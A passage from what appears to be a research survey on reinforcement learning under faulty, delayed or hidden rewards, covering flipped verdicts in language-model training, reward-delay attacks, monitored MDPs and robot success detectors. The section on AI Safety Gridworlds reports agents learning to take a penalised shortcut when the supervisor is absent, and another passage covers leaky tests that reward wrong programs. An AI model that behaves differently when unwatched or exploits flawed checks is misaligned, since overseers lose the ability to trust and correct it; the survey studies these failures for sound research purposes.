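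Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of flickering verdicts in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the verdict on a chosen share of the questions, rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones. Gupta and Joshi give the exact results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model's score rose from 4.82% to 75.85% with no questions flipped, and to 72.02% with 40% flipped. With 50% flipped, where $J$ is 0, the model did not learn.

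This tolerance probably depends heavily on what the model could already do. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First, I need to". The same model still scored above 70%. Training can succeed with a poor signal if it mainly gets a model to use reasoning it has already acquired.

Other models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. How the errors are spread also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, whose results appear in the survey, found that flipping whole groups of answers at rates of up to 15% kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study in the survey, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points,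 depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the set-up may explain part of the loss.

The gains from random rewards on MATH-500 are weak evidence that a signal with a $J$ of 0 can teach a model anything new. Completely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on that benchmark, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations: clipping may strengthen habits the model already has, the test problems may have been in its training data, or strong models may benefit for other reasons. The second explanation has good support. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for a Llama model, and on an uncontaminated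 benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Most verifiers in use have a $J$ well above zero. Based on error rates in the survey, $J$ was about 0.90 for a rule-based checker on MATH-500 and about 0.50 for a language model acting as the verifier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined real programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Training did not increase the share of these false positives in three model families, which is what the theory predicts for a positive $J$. But the tests wrongly rewarded 8.82% of the programs, and close to half of those were actually incorrect, mostly on a limited set of tasks.

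### Small steps average out the noise

The gap between average rewards matters for Q-learning too. When 40% of verdicts are flipped, the estimate for a successful action averages about 0.6 and that for a failing one about 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, each estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so at any given moment there is roughly a 10% chance that the failing action has the higher estimate. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 and makes this mistake very rare, but learning takes about ten times as long.

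Step size can matter a great deal even when the reward is correct. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, trained SpireZero, an agent that plays the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. Luck plays a large part in each game, so the policy updates computed from two batches of more than 100,000 decisions could be almost unrelated, even for a skilled agent. The team continued training an agent that won 73% of its games for another 40 million decisions. It kept its win rate with the team's usual small steps, but its win rate fell to between 5% and 11% with the step sizes typical for its learning algorithm.

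### Rewards that arrive late

A delay of a few steps can ruin learning even if every reward is correct. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who controls the software that schedules a robot's computations and can delay rewards but not change them. They tested the attack on agents learning the Atari games Pong and Breakout with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each action.

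With reward delays of up to eight steps, the agents scored close to −21 in Pong, the score for losing every point, and close to zero in Breakout. Normal training worked very well in both games. Random delays and a fixed delay of eight steps did about as much harm as a strategy optimized to minimize the score. Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps made the results only slightly worse.

Stamping each reward with a time and rejecting any that arrived out of order did not protect the agents. The attacker could still delay or drop rewards, and agents still scored around −20 in Pong. Keeping rewards in order is not enough because Q-learning uses each reward to update the estimate for a specific action in a specific state. For example, if the cup robot releases the cup at step 3 and pulls its arm back at step 5, it should receive the rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If the 1 arrives two steps late, the rewards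 are still in order, but the update credits the robot for pulling back its arm. If the delay varies, the credit goes to a different action in each attempt.

A constant delay should in principle be easier to handle, since Q-learning passes value back from later steps to earlier ones. But this works only if the later state shows whether the earlier action succeeded, and after eight steps the screen may not show this clearly.

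Networks that had already learned to play also lost their skill quickly when training continued with mistimed rewards. The experiments cover one family of algorithms and two games. In the test where the attacker kept rewards in order, it could also drop them, so lateness may not explain the whole loss. The results are still a strong reason to record which step each reward belongs to, as the Robometer software does.

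### How long trained behavior lasts without its reward

In plain Q-learning, extra practice does not slow the decline, but in animals it often does. A rat that has pressed a lever for food over a long period is slower to stop once the food no longer depends on pressing. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, reproduced this pattern with an agent made of two networks. One network chooses the actions through a policy $\pi$. The other learns a simple default policy $\pi_0$ that imitates the agent's usual behavior. Training maximizes

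$$E_\pi[R] - \lambda\,[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $L(\pi_0)$ measures how complex the default is, $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ measures how far the agent departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of both penalties.

After short training, the default policy has barely learned to press the lever, so the agent stops soon after the reward no longer depends on pressing. After long training, the default policy strongly favors pressing, and the penalty for departing from it keeps the agent pressing for longer. Disabling the default network weakened this effect. The KL penalty used with language models has a similar form, but its reference is usually the model from before this training, so the penalty should speed up the loss of a trained behavior when the reward disappears.

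Whether a behavior fades also depends on whether it exposes the agent to the changed reward. In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) gave agents in small grid worlds seven harmful tendencies, each by changing one reward term or the discount factor. Prasad then continued training, either leaving the cause in place or removing it.

| Trained tendency | Measure | Cause kept | Cause removed |
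|---|---|---|---|
| Staying close to lava | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Returning to a checkpoint for a bonus | Rate of checking | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Staying on a bonus tile | Share of time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Standing still because moving has a cost | Share of forward moves | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Avoiding a valuable goal near lava | Share choosing that goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Avoiding a route with a shock | Share choosing that route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
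| Taking a small reward nearby | Share choosing the larger, distant one | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The first three tendencies disappeared. An agent that returns to a bonus tile gets no bonus, so it goes back to pursuing the normal goal. The other four largely persisted. Before the manipulation, for instance, agents had chosen the goal near the lava 73% of the time. An agent that avoids a route gets no evidence that the shock is gone, and the safe detour still works well enough.

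Agents began using the routes they had avoided when the safe alternative carried a penalty that faded to zero during training. They chose the goal near the lava 93% of the time and the route with the former shock 90% of the time, and they continued to do so without the penalty. Offering a reward on the avoided route did not help, because the agents never went there to collect it. These are small simulations with only five runs for each result in the table. More training might have removed some of the remaining tendencies.

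SpireZero had the same difficulty in a much larger task. A game update weakened a card called Forgotten Ritual. The card had always given the player energy, but now did so only if the player had removed another card from the fight that turn. Before the update, the agent took the card three out of every four times it could. That rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero.

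Wang and colleagues then restored the original rule. They offered the card to the adapted agent 156 times, and the agent never took it. During further training, it still did not take the card for roughly another 200 million decisions. Its preference for the card began to recover only through the few occasions when the game itself put a copy in its hand. Recovering to half the former level took 400 to 500 million decisions, more than ten times as long as the decline.

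The reward in this experiment was accurate throughout, so dropping the weakened card was a reasonable response. But a temporary fault in a success signal would create the same sequence, in which an action stops being rewarded and is later rewarded again. As in the shelf and tray example, each attempt provides evidence against the action while the agent still takes it often, but the agent gets little evidence of any kind once it rarely takes the action.

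Forced practice also helped here. In half of the training games, the team made an agent take any card from a related family that the game offered, and excluded these forced choices from the learning signal. In its other games, the agent began to choose such cards without being forced, starting with one that is useful on its own.

### When a policy collapses

An agent can also lose nearly all useful behavior and settle into inaction or repetition, which researchers call policy collapse. Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, studied this in a 20-by-20 grid where the agent receives a reward of 10 at the goal and loses 0.01 on each ordinary step. In a central 5-by-5 zone, every action brings the same penalty, so the reward there is effectively stuck at a negative value.

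A standard deep Q-learning agent reached the goal in almost no episodes. Once inside the zone, it usually stayed there in a loop until the episode ended after 500 steps. An agent with an extra reward for curiosity did no better. Its bonus came from events it could not predict, and the penalty soon became perfectly predictable.

Staying in the zone was a mistake even if the agent did not know where the goal was. The penalty is 0.1 per step in the written description but 2.0 in a diagram. Even with the smaller figure and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty for staying forever is 10, compared with 1 for wandering outside. The agents had failed to learn this difference.

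Shahid added a network that estimates from recent penalties how hopeless the situation is. If the estimate exceeds 0.8 while the agent is inside the zone, and the system has not intervened in the last ten steps, the system makes the agent take a random move. Agents with this addition escaped quickly and reached the goal in most episodes. Without further training, they also coped with two new kinds of trap, one that blocked most movements and one that sent them back to the start.

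However, the comparison favors the new method because the designer gave the system the trap's location, which the other agents lacked. With a broken success classifier, nobody would know in advance where the reward would stick. The system's interventions are also just random moves in one of four directions, so a simple rule that adds random moves inside the zone might do as well, but the experiments did not test one.

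## What can an agent do when it knows that its reward is hidden?

A faulty reward misleads an agent because it looks like any other reward. If the software reports "no reading" instead, the agent can keep its old estimates and look for situations where it can observe the reward.

Researchers study this case with monitored Markov decision processes (Mon-MDPs), in which a monitor either shows the agent its reward or hides it. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The monitor is a second Markov decision process, with its own states, actions and rewards. For the cup robot, the monitor's state could be whether the camera is on, its action could be a request to switch the camera on, and its reward could be a small penalty for each request.

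If the true reward at step $t$ is $r^E_t$, the agent receives

$$\hat r_t = f(r^E_t,\, s^M_t,\, a^M_t)$$

where $s^M_t$ and $a^M_t$ are the monitor's state and action, and the result is either a number or $\bot$. The agent's goal is to maximize

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r^E_t + r^M_t)$$

where $r^M_t$ is the monitor's reward. This sum contains the true reward, whether or not the agent observes it. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves. The agent receives only $\bot$ from then on, but the task is the same, as it was for the robot that spilled water while its owner was out. An agent therefore gains nothing by avoiding supervision, except any cost of the monitoring itself.

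### Why an optimist keeps taking the small coin

Many learning algorithms explore through optimism. They start with a high reward estimate for every action and choose the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than estimated, the estimate falls and the agent tries something else.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how this can fail in a corridor with a coin at each end. The agent starts next to the small coin on the left, and the large coin is at the far right. The agent can observe a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty.

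Suppose the corridor has ten cells, the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, and pressing the button gives a reward of -1. The discount factor is 0.99, and the agent initially values both coins at 1.

| Plan | Agent's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin without monitoring | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Take the right coin without monitoring | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Press the button, then take the right coin | −0.07 at most | −0.07 at most |

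If the rewards were visible, the first visit to the left coin would lower the agent's estimate of the coin's value to 0.1, and it would go right next time. With monitoring off, the agent receives $\bot$ and has no reason to change its estimate of 1, so it takes the left coin again in every episode. The best policy is to walk right without pressing the button, since the large coin counts even if the agent doesn't observe its value. But the agent can only discover this by pressing the button first, and an optimistic agent never chooses an action it already rates as worse than another.

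More frequent feedback doesn't solve the problem. In a variant that Parisi and colleagues describe, every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

### Exploring without using the reward

The 2024 method makes exploration independent of the reward. At each time step $t$, the agent

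1. finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often, and the number of times $N$ that it has tried it;
2. calculates $\beta = \log t / N$;
3. heads for that combination if $\beta$ is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

Each combination includes the monitor's state, so taking the coin with monitoring on counts separately from taking it with monitoring off. The agent learns how to reach each combination by using Q-learning to train a separate value function for it, with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that combination and 0 otherwise. The agent can always calculate this reward, whatever the monitor returns.

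The agent also needs a reward model to learn the task, which is a table of the average reward observed so far for each environment state and action. The agent uses these averages whenever it receives $\bot$. In the corridor, the agent eventually presses the button because it has rarely done so. It then observes both coins' rewards and learns to walk right with monitoring off. Parisi and colleagues proved that the method converges to the best policy if the agent can get from any state to any other, can observe every reward under some circumstances, and never observes a false reward.

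The tests used eight small environments, the largest with 36 cells, with full visibility and with five kinds of monitor. One monitor randomly hid coins and penalties half the time. The others required the agent to give up some reward for each observation, press a button, pick the one available expert out of four, or take a series of reward-reducing actions in the right order. The five rival methods included pure optimism and bonuses for rarely tried actions, and all used the same kind of reward model.

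Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of its 100 runs across all environments and monitors, though its lead was not significant in River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward. Optimism worked best when the environment was predictable and all rewards were visible, but randomly hiding some rewards was enough to make it settle on worse policies. The agent's reward model started with random values, and the agent stopped exploring before it had corrected them.

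This exploration takes many steps. With the threshold of 0.01 used in the experiments, an agent at step 40,000 must have tried every combination about 1,060 times before it stops exploring. In one River Swim run of that length, the least-tried combination had only 374 visits. The agents were still exploring when training ended, and the reported scores come from separate tests in which they followed their current best estimates. The method also aims to try everything about equally often, including toxic clouds with a reward of −10. This is harmless in a simulated grid, but a real robot could damage itself or its surroundings.

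### Assuming the worst

Some rewards may never be visible, for instance because no supervisor works in the evening. With no rewards to average, the reward table keeps its random starting value. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go in three directions. Going right leads to a snake, and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. Their agent tries left for a while, then assumes the worst and goes up.

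The agent considers every problem that would look the same to it and picks the one in which every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value. The best policy for that problem is called minimax-optimal. If the agent can observe every reward at some point, the minimax-optimal policy is also the best policy for the actual problem.

Pessimism creates a difficulty of its own, because an agent that assumes the worst about an unseen reward may never go and check. The 2025 algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent gets a bonus for trying actions whose rewards it has never seen. The bonus is a high-end estimate of the chance that the reward will be visible. After $n$ attempts without an observation, it equals

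$$1 - e^{-c/n}$$

where the constant $c$ sets the level of confidence. If $c$ is 3, the bonus is 0.95 after one failed attempt, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up. In "optimize" episodes, it gives every reward it has never seen the lowest possible value and tries to do well at the task. The number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so they become rare.

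Kazemipour and colleagues proved a limit on how many steps the agent can spend on a policy clearly worse than the minimax-optimal one. The limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero probability of observing a reward. It is therefore 20 times higher for a sensor that works 5% of the time than for one that always works. They also showed, for a simpler problem, that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on $\rho$.

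They compared the algorithm with the 2024 method in a grid called Bottleneck, which contains a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards are never visible. The new agent learned to reach the treasure while avoiding the snake and those cells, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 method kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards. When the new agent had a correct model of the monitor from the start, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

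The test favored a pessimistic agent because the unobservable cells did give −10. If one of them had contained a larger treasure, the same agent would have avoided it. The older method was also at a disadvantage because its starting values were random. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that low starting values would eventually lead it to the cautious policy too.

The 48 combinations of environment and monitor from the 2024 study are a fairer comparison, because in them the agent can observe every reward under some circumstances. The new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five, although the team tuned the algorithm's settings by hand for each environment.

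### Hopeless problems

In some problems, the agent cannot learn which behavior is right, however much it explores. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) calls a problem unsolvable if no single policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. A problem is hopeless if every policy is best under at least one such function. The snake example is unsolvable but not hopeless, since the agent can learn that gold is better than a snake.

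A cup robot whose classifier was unplugged before training began would have no way to learn where to put cups. It could learn how its arm moves and where cups tend to fall, but it couldn't tell from those observations that the shelf is better than the floor. Assuming the lowest possible reward wouldn't help, because every action would then have the same reward. If that reward were negative and the robot could end the episode early, the pessimistic policy would be to end it as soon as possible.

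If the classifier fails later in training, the robot is much better off. For example, if it has already observed a reward of 1 for releasing the cup on the shelf, its reward model keeps that value, and the robot can go on practising the movement without the classifier.

### Estimating hidden rewards from visible ones

A neural network can generalize between similar states, whereas a table treats every state separately and can't use a reward observed in one to predict the reward in another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10-by-10 grid, a task for which a table would need to cover more than $10^{21}$ states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The researchers trained one network to predict rewards from examples where the reward was visible, and a second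 to choose actions using those predictions.

In the first experiment, the robot could observe its reward for a step in exchange for a penalty of 0.2. With the reward model, it soon stopped observing the reward and performed almost as well as possible. A version that treated a hidden reward ($\bot$) as 0 took the penalty at every step. Another version ignored steps with hidden rewards and learned to observe the reward whenever it watered a plant, because it learned only from steps where it had taken the penalty.

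They then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. A table cannot solve this problem, because no observation can show whether plants on the right need water. The robot with the reward model nevertheless watered plants in both halves and collected about the same reward in each. Its average squared prediction error on the hidden rewards was 1.004 times its error on the visible ones. The network predicts similar rewards for similar plants, which was correct here because the designers built the same rule into both halves.

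The guess failed when the right half also contained cacti. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, but the robot never observed that penalty. It watered cacti about as often as plants, although its input marked them as a different type. The error ratio rose to more than two billion, mostly because predictions on the left were almost perfect. Confusing +1 with −1 gives a squared error of 4, so the error on visible rewards must have been around a billionth. An engineer who checked the model only against visible rewards would therefore have found nothing wrong.

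To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Their method repeatedly draws ten of these models and improves the policy using the five that predict the lowest reward for it, or only the lowest one. Where the training data includes plenty of examples, the models make similar predictions, so using the lowest ones changes the policy little. For an unfamiliar plant, the predictions can differ widely, and the lowest ones discourage watering.

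In this test, the left half contained both plants and cacti, while the right half also had types that the robot had never seen with a visible reward. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new type an average of about 4.0 times per episode, nearly as often as the ordinary plants around it, though runs varied widely (confidence interval 0.8 to 8.0). The new plant's three-digit code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus, which may have made it look like an especially good plant. Using the five most pessimistic of ten reward models reduced the average to about 0.8, and using only the most pessimistic one made little further difference. Both cautious policies watered ordinary plants more often than the single-model policy did.

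This kind of caution depends on the models disagreeing. If all 500 wrongly predict a reward for watering some plant, even a robot that follows the most pessimistic one will water it. Caution also fails when the new plant does need water, because the robot lets it dry out.

### When the supervisor is absent

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests whether an agent behaves the same with and without supervision. The agent moves through a small grid in which the shortest route to the goal crosses a yellow tile. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the tile carries a penalty of 30 only when the supervisor is present.

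The agent is supposed to take the long way round in every episode. A separate performance score, which the agent never observes, deducts 30 points for the shortcut whether or not the supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

It is debatable whether this counts as a failure of the algorithms. In unsupervised episodes, they received an ordinary reward and no penalty for taking the shortcut, and they learned this correctly. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test can seem unfair and that the algorithms had no mechanism for passing it. They chose this design because they want agents to follow the intention behind a reward even when the reward is incomplete.

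In the Mon-MDP framework, the tile would return $\bot$ in unsupervised episodes, so the agent would know that a reward exists but is hidden. A reward model could then learn the penalty of 30 from supervised episodes and apply it in unsupervised ones. The model that Mohammedalamen and Bowling use takes only the environment's state and action as input, not the monitor's state, so it can't learn different rewards for supervised and unsupervised steps. Leike and colleagues had already suggested that a learned reward predictor could stand in for an absent supervisor, provided it generalized correctly. They also proposed random inspections and penalizing agents whose actions depend on the supervisor's presence.

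### A stuck signal doesn't look hidden

All the Mon-MDP methods above require the agent to be told when a reward is missing. When a camera freezes, the agent gets no such warning, so it records the false zeros in its reward table as real observations, which lowers the average.

The pessimistic algorithm is no safer. It assumes the worst only about rewards it has never observed, so a single false 0 replaces the worst case with an ordinary estimate and removes the bonus for trying to observe that reward. The 2024 method would keep returning to the shelf and collecting more false zeros.

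Engineers can bring some of these faults within the framework by checking the sensor separately. If the camera's images stop changing or their time stamps stop advancing, the software can return $\bot$ until someone repairs the camera. This only catches faults that the engineers anticipated. A working camera whose classifier labels a full shelf as empty would pass all such checks. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy or deliberately false rewards to future work.

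## What does a robot do when a detector wrongly reports a step as finished or unfinished?

A faulty success signal can mislead a robot with fixed weights if the signal determines when the robot moves to its next step. The robot abandons a step too early after a false "done" and keeps working on a completed step after a false "not done". The harm depends largely on how long the error lasts and on whether anything else in the system checks the scene.

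The most direct evidence comes from a June 2026 Google DeepMind study by Hu and colleagues, which tested the combination of planner and VLA described earlier. The planner receives the overall task, the current scene and a record of recent steps. It writes one command that the robot should be able to finish within ten seconds, such as "put the banana in the bowl". The software checks the termination condition before each of the VLA's movements. Once the condition holds, the planner looks at the scene again and writes the next command.

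### A detector, a timer or an estimate

Hu and colleagues compared three termination conditions on a simulated two-armed robot at a table. They tested five tasks in each of three categories and ran 200 trials per task, each limited to two minutes. Short tasks involve one object. Long tasks involve several, such as putting three cubes into a green cup. Reasoning tasks describe an object indirectly, for example as the thing "you pour coffee in".

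| Termination condition | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Fixed timer (8 seconds) | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Time estimated by the planner | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

The planner's estimates did worst on long tasks, probably because the VLA takes a different amount of time on each try. The choice of method made little difference on short tasks, which don't need a sequence of commands.

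The simulated detector was a vision-language model that received camera images along with data from the simulator about which objects were touching, which a real detector would not have. For a "pick up" command, its instructions required the object to touch the gripper and not the table. The 57.4% is therefore close to the best that a detector could achieve with this planner and VLA.

The detector's lead over the timer on long tasks is also uncertain. The five-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error. But the paper's memory experiment lists 58.2%, rather than 52.4%, for what appears to be the same timer set-up, with identical scores in the other two categories. One of the two figures is presumably a mistake, and if it is the 52.4%, the detector had no lead on long tasks.

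On a real robot, the team tested a detector that used no simulator data. With it, the robot placed 12 of 15 fruits on the right plates, compared with 9 for a simpler system with a timer and 3 for the VLA alone. The best system also had a better planner setup, so this test doesn't isolate the detector's contribution.

### Adding errors on purpose

Hu and colleagues then added false positives and false negatives to the simulated detector's output in separate tests. At an error rate of 10%, neither kind reduced success, which even rose slightly. At 30% and 50%, false positives reduced success drastically, while false negatives reduced it only moderately.

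Some arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Suppose a step needs 20 checks before it is complete, and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false "done". The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A false negative matters only once the step is complete, and then the next check will probably correct it. If each check misses the success with probability $q$, the average number of extra checks is

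$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a detector's errors are independent from check to check, false negatives delay the end of a step by an average of 0.43 checks at a 30% error rate and one check at 50%. A single false positive is enough to end a step early, but a long delay requires many false negatives in a row.

The 10% setting did no harm, even though it could cut short most steps, because an interruption does little damage in itself. In a separate test of the timer, returning control to the planner more often generally improved results, although it required more computation. Hu and colleagues suggest that false positives do damage because the planner also receives false feedback that the command is complete, so it moves on. At an error rate of 50%, this happens after two checks on average, which leaves the VLA little time to act.

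The slight improvement at 10% may have come from commands that the VLA couldn't carry out. If a command could end only when a perfect detector reported it finished, the VLA would keep trying such a command until time ran out, whereas a false "done" lets the planner try something else. The study didn't test this explanation.

### Errors that last

The experiment drew each error independently, so a wrong report at one check did not make another more likely at the next. Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector is likely to repeat its mistakes from one check to the next. For example, if the rim of a bowl hides the banana in one picture, it will probably hide it in the next. The signal is then effectively stuck for that step, and calculations that assume independent errors no longer apply.

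| Error rate | New chance of error at each check | Same error throughout the step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% false positives, 20 checks | 88% of steps receive a false "done" | 10% of steps receive a false "done" |
| 30% false negatives | "Done" arrives 0.43 checks late on average | "Done" never arrives in 30% of steps |

In a four-step task, independent false negatives at a rate of 30% would add fewer than two extra checks on average. Persistent false negatives at the same rate would leave the robot stuck at some step in $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$ of attempts. The moderate damage in the experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a robot would cope with persistent false negatives. Hu and colleagues make a similar point using their timer results, in which long intervals between planner calls caused many multi-step tasks to run out of time.

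A time limit on each command would reduce this risk, because the planner would regain control even if "done" never arrived. The team recommends intervals of four to eight seconds for a timer used alone. They did not report testing a timer and a detector together.

Another common precaution is to wait for several matching verdicts in a row. If the robot moves on only after three consecutive "done" verdicts, and each check of an unfinished step has an independent 10% chance of a false positive, fewer than 2% of steps lasting 20 checks would end early. However, the robot waits longer after a real success. With a 30% false negative rate, it needs 6.4 checks on average to get three consecutive "done" verdicts, compared with three if there were no false negatives. The rule doesn't protect against a persistent false positive, because the second and third verdicts repeat the same error.

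### Why a second look helps

A robot can recover from a false "done" if its planner chooses each command from the current scene. Suppose the detector reports that the banana is in the bowl when it is still on the table. The planner can repeat the command because the scene still shows the banana on the table, and this takes only a few extra seconds. In the real-robot test, the robot put a fruit in the wrong place and corrected this a few commands later. That mistake was in the movement, not the detector, but recovery from a false verdict would work the same way.

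A robot that follows a fixed list of steps has no such chance. In the two-stage cooking task described earlier, a false report of success in the first stage would make the robot put the lid on an empty pot.

The second look helps only if the planner interprets the scene correctly. With camera images alone, the robot completed 38.8% of long tasks, compared with 52.4% when the planner also received a text description based on the simulator's contact data. That description was part of the standard set-up, so the planner probably had it in the error test too and could check the corrupted verdicts against accurate information about the scene. On a real robot, the planner and the detector may rely on the same camera, and a view that misleads one could mislead the other. False positives could therefore do more harm there than they did in the simulation.

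A detector's false report can also affect later planning. In some versions of the system, a model summarizes the earlier commands for the planner from a list that marks each one as successful or not. A command wrongly marked as successful would stay marked that way even if the detector's next report was correct.

A persistent false positive is harder to recover from. The planner may see that the banana is still on the table and repeat the command, but the software checks the termination condition before the arm moves. If the detector still reports "done", control returns to the planner without any movement. The planner could repeat the same command until the two minutes are up. Ignoring the detector for the first few seconds of each command would at least give the arm time to act.

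### When the scene doesn't show what happened

Looking again works for bananas and cups because the result stays visible. Other events leave no visible trace, so the robot needs a record of what has happened. Researchers often use a reward machine for this. It is a small diagram of the stages of a task, with arrows that specify which event leads from one stage to the next and what reward comes with it. If $u_t$ is the current stage and $e_t$ is the set of events detected at that step, the next stage is

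$$u_{t+1} = \delta(u_t, e_t)$$

where $\delta$ stands for the arrows. The policy receives the stage as an input alongside its observations. One wrong detection can therefore change the policy's input for the rest of the attempt.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a mining robot on a small grid. The robot has to dig up gold on the right-hand side and take it to a depot in the bottom left corner. The reward machine has one stage for "no gold yet" and another for "has gold". Reaching the depot ends the attempt, and the robot earns a reward of 1 only if it has brought gold.

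In a later version of the task, two cells closer to the depot contain iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that the robot can't reliably distinguish from gold. The robot's detector gives one of these cells a 60% probability of containing gold. If the robot acts on whichever outcome is more likely, it treats the cell as gold and moves to the "has gold" stage after a single dig. It then takes the pyrite to the depot and ends the attempt with no reward.

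In the 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues gradually increased the detector's errors. Acting on the likelier verdict worked well as long as every cell stayed on the correct side of 50%, but failed as soon as the detector misclassified a cell.

### Keeping a probability for each stage

Instead of committing to one stage, the robot can keep a probability for each. Let $b$ be the probability that it already has gold, and $p$ the detector's probability that the latest dig produced some. A simple update is

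$$b \leftarrow b + (1-b)\,p$$

Suppose the robot digs repeatedly in a cell with a 30% probability of gold. The update raises $b$ to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. After $k$ digs, $b$ is $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 0.97 after ten digs. The correct probability is still 0.30, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold. The update treats each dig as an independent chance of finding gold, although the detector is only repeating its first estimate.

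*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches with a third that accounts for repeated readings. In the mining task, the third method ignored every dig in a cell after the first. In the other tasks, it used a neural network to estimate the current stage from the whole history of observations. Agents behaved quite differently under the three methods.

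| Task | Acting on the likelier verdict | Treating every reading as independent | Accounting for repeated readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Stays outside | Goes in and does the chores |

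In the traffic task, a car with only a forward-facing camera has to fetch a package. The car can't see the traffic light when it reverses through the junction. The light is usually not red, so the more likely verdict is always that the car has done nothing wrong.

In the kitchen task, each of three chores has a one in three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see this from outside the kitchen. The independent update treats every step the robot spends outside as another one in three chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, it gives each chore a 98% probability of being complete, so the robot has little reason to go in. Acting on whichever verdict is more likely works here only because, at a one in three chance, the robot treats each chore as not done and goes into the kitchen.

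In all three tasks and a fourth, the method that accounts for repeated readings performed about as well as a policy that received the true stage. An earlier version did equally well in the traffic and kitchen tasks in 2022. The method's main drawback is the training data it needs. For each task that used a neural network, the team collected 2,000 episodes labeled with the true stages, which may be impractical for a real robot. All the policies learned from true rewards, so these results don't cover policies trained on rewards from the faulty detector.

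In the fourth task, a small robot car has to touch a pillar of a given color and then enter a portal. All three methods produced good policies, even though two of them estimated the stage of the task poorly when the car moved at random. Their estimates were least certain when the car was near the distance that counts as touching, and a trained car could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer to the pillar. A policy can sometimes learn to avoid situations where its detector is unreliable.

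### When the stages themselves are uncertain

The robots above received a correct reward machine from their designers. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prob-IRM, which instead works out the stages from noisy detections. It draws several plausible sequences of events from each recorded attempt, then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them and can leave unlikely ones unexplained. The policy then receives a probability for each stage, calculated with the independent update. The method assumes the agent knows for certain whether each attempt succeeded, so only the detections along the way are noisy.

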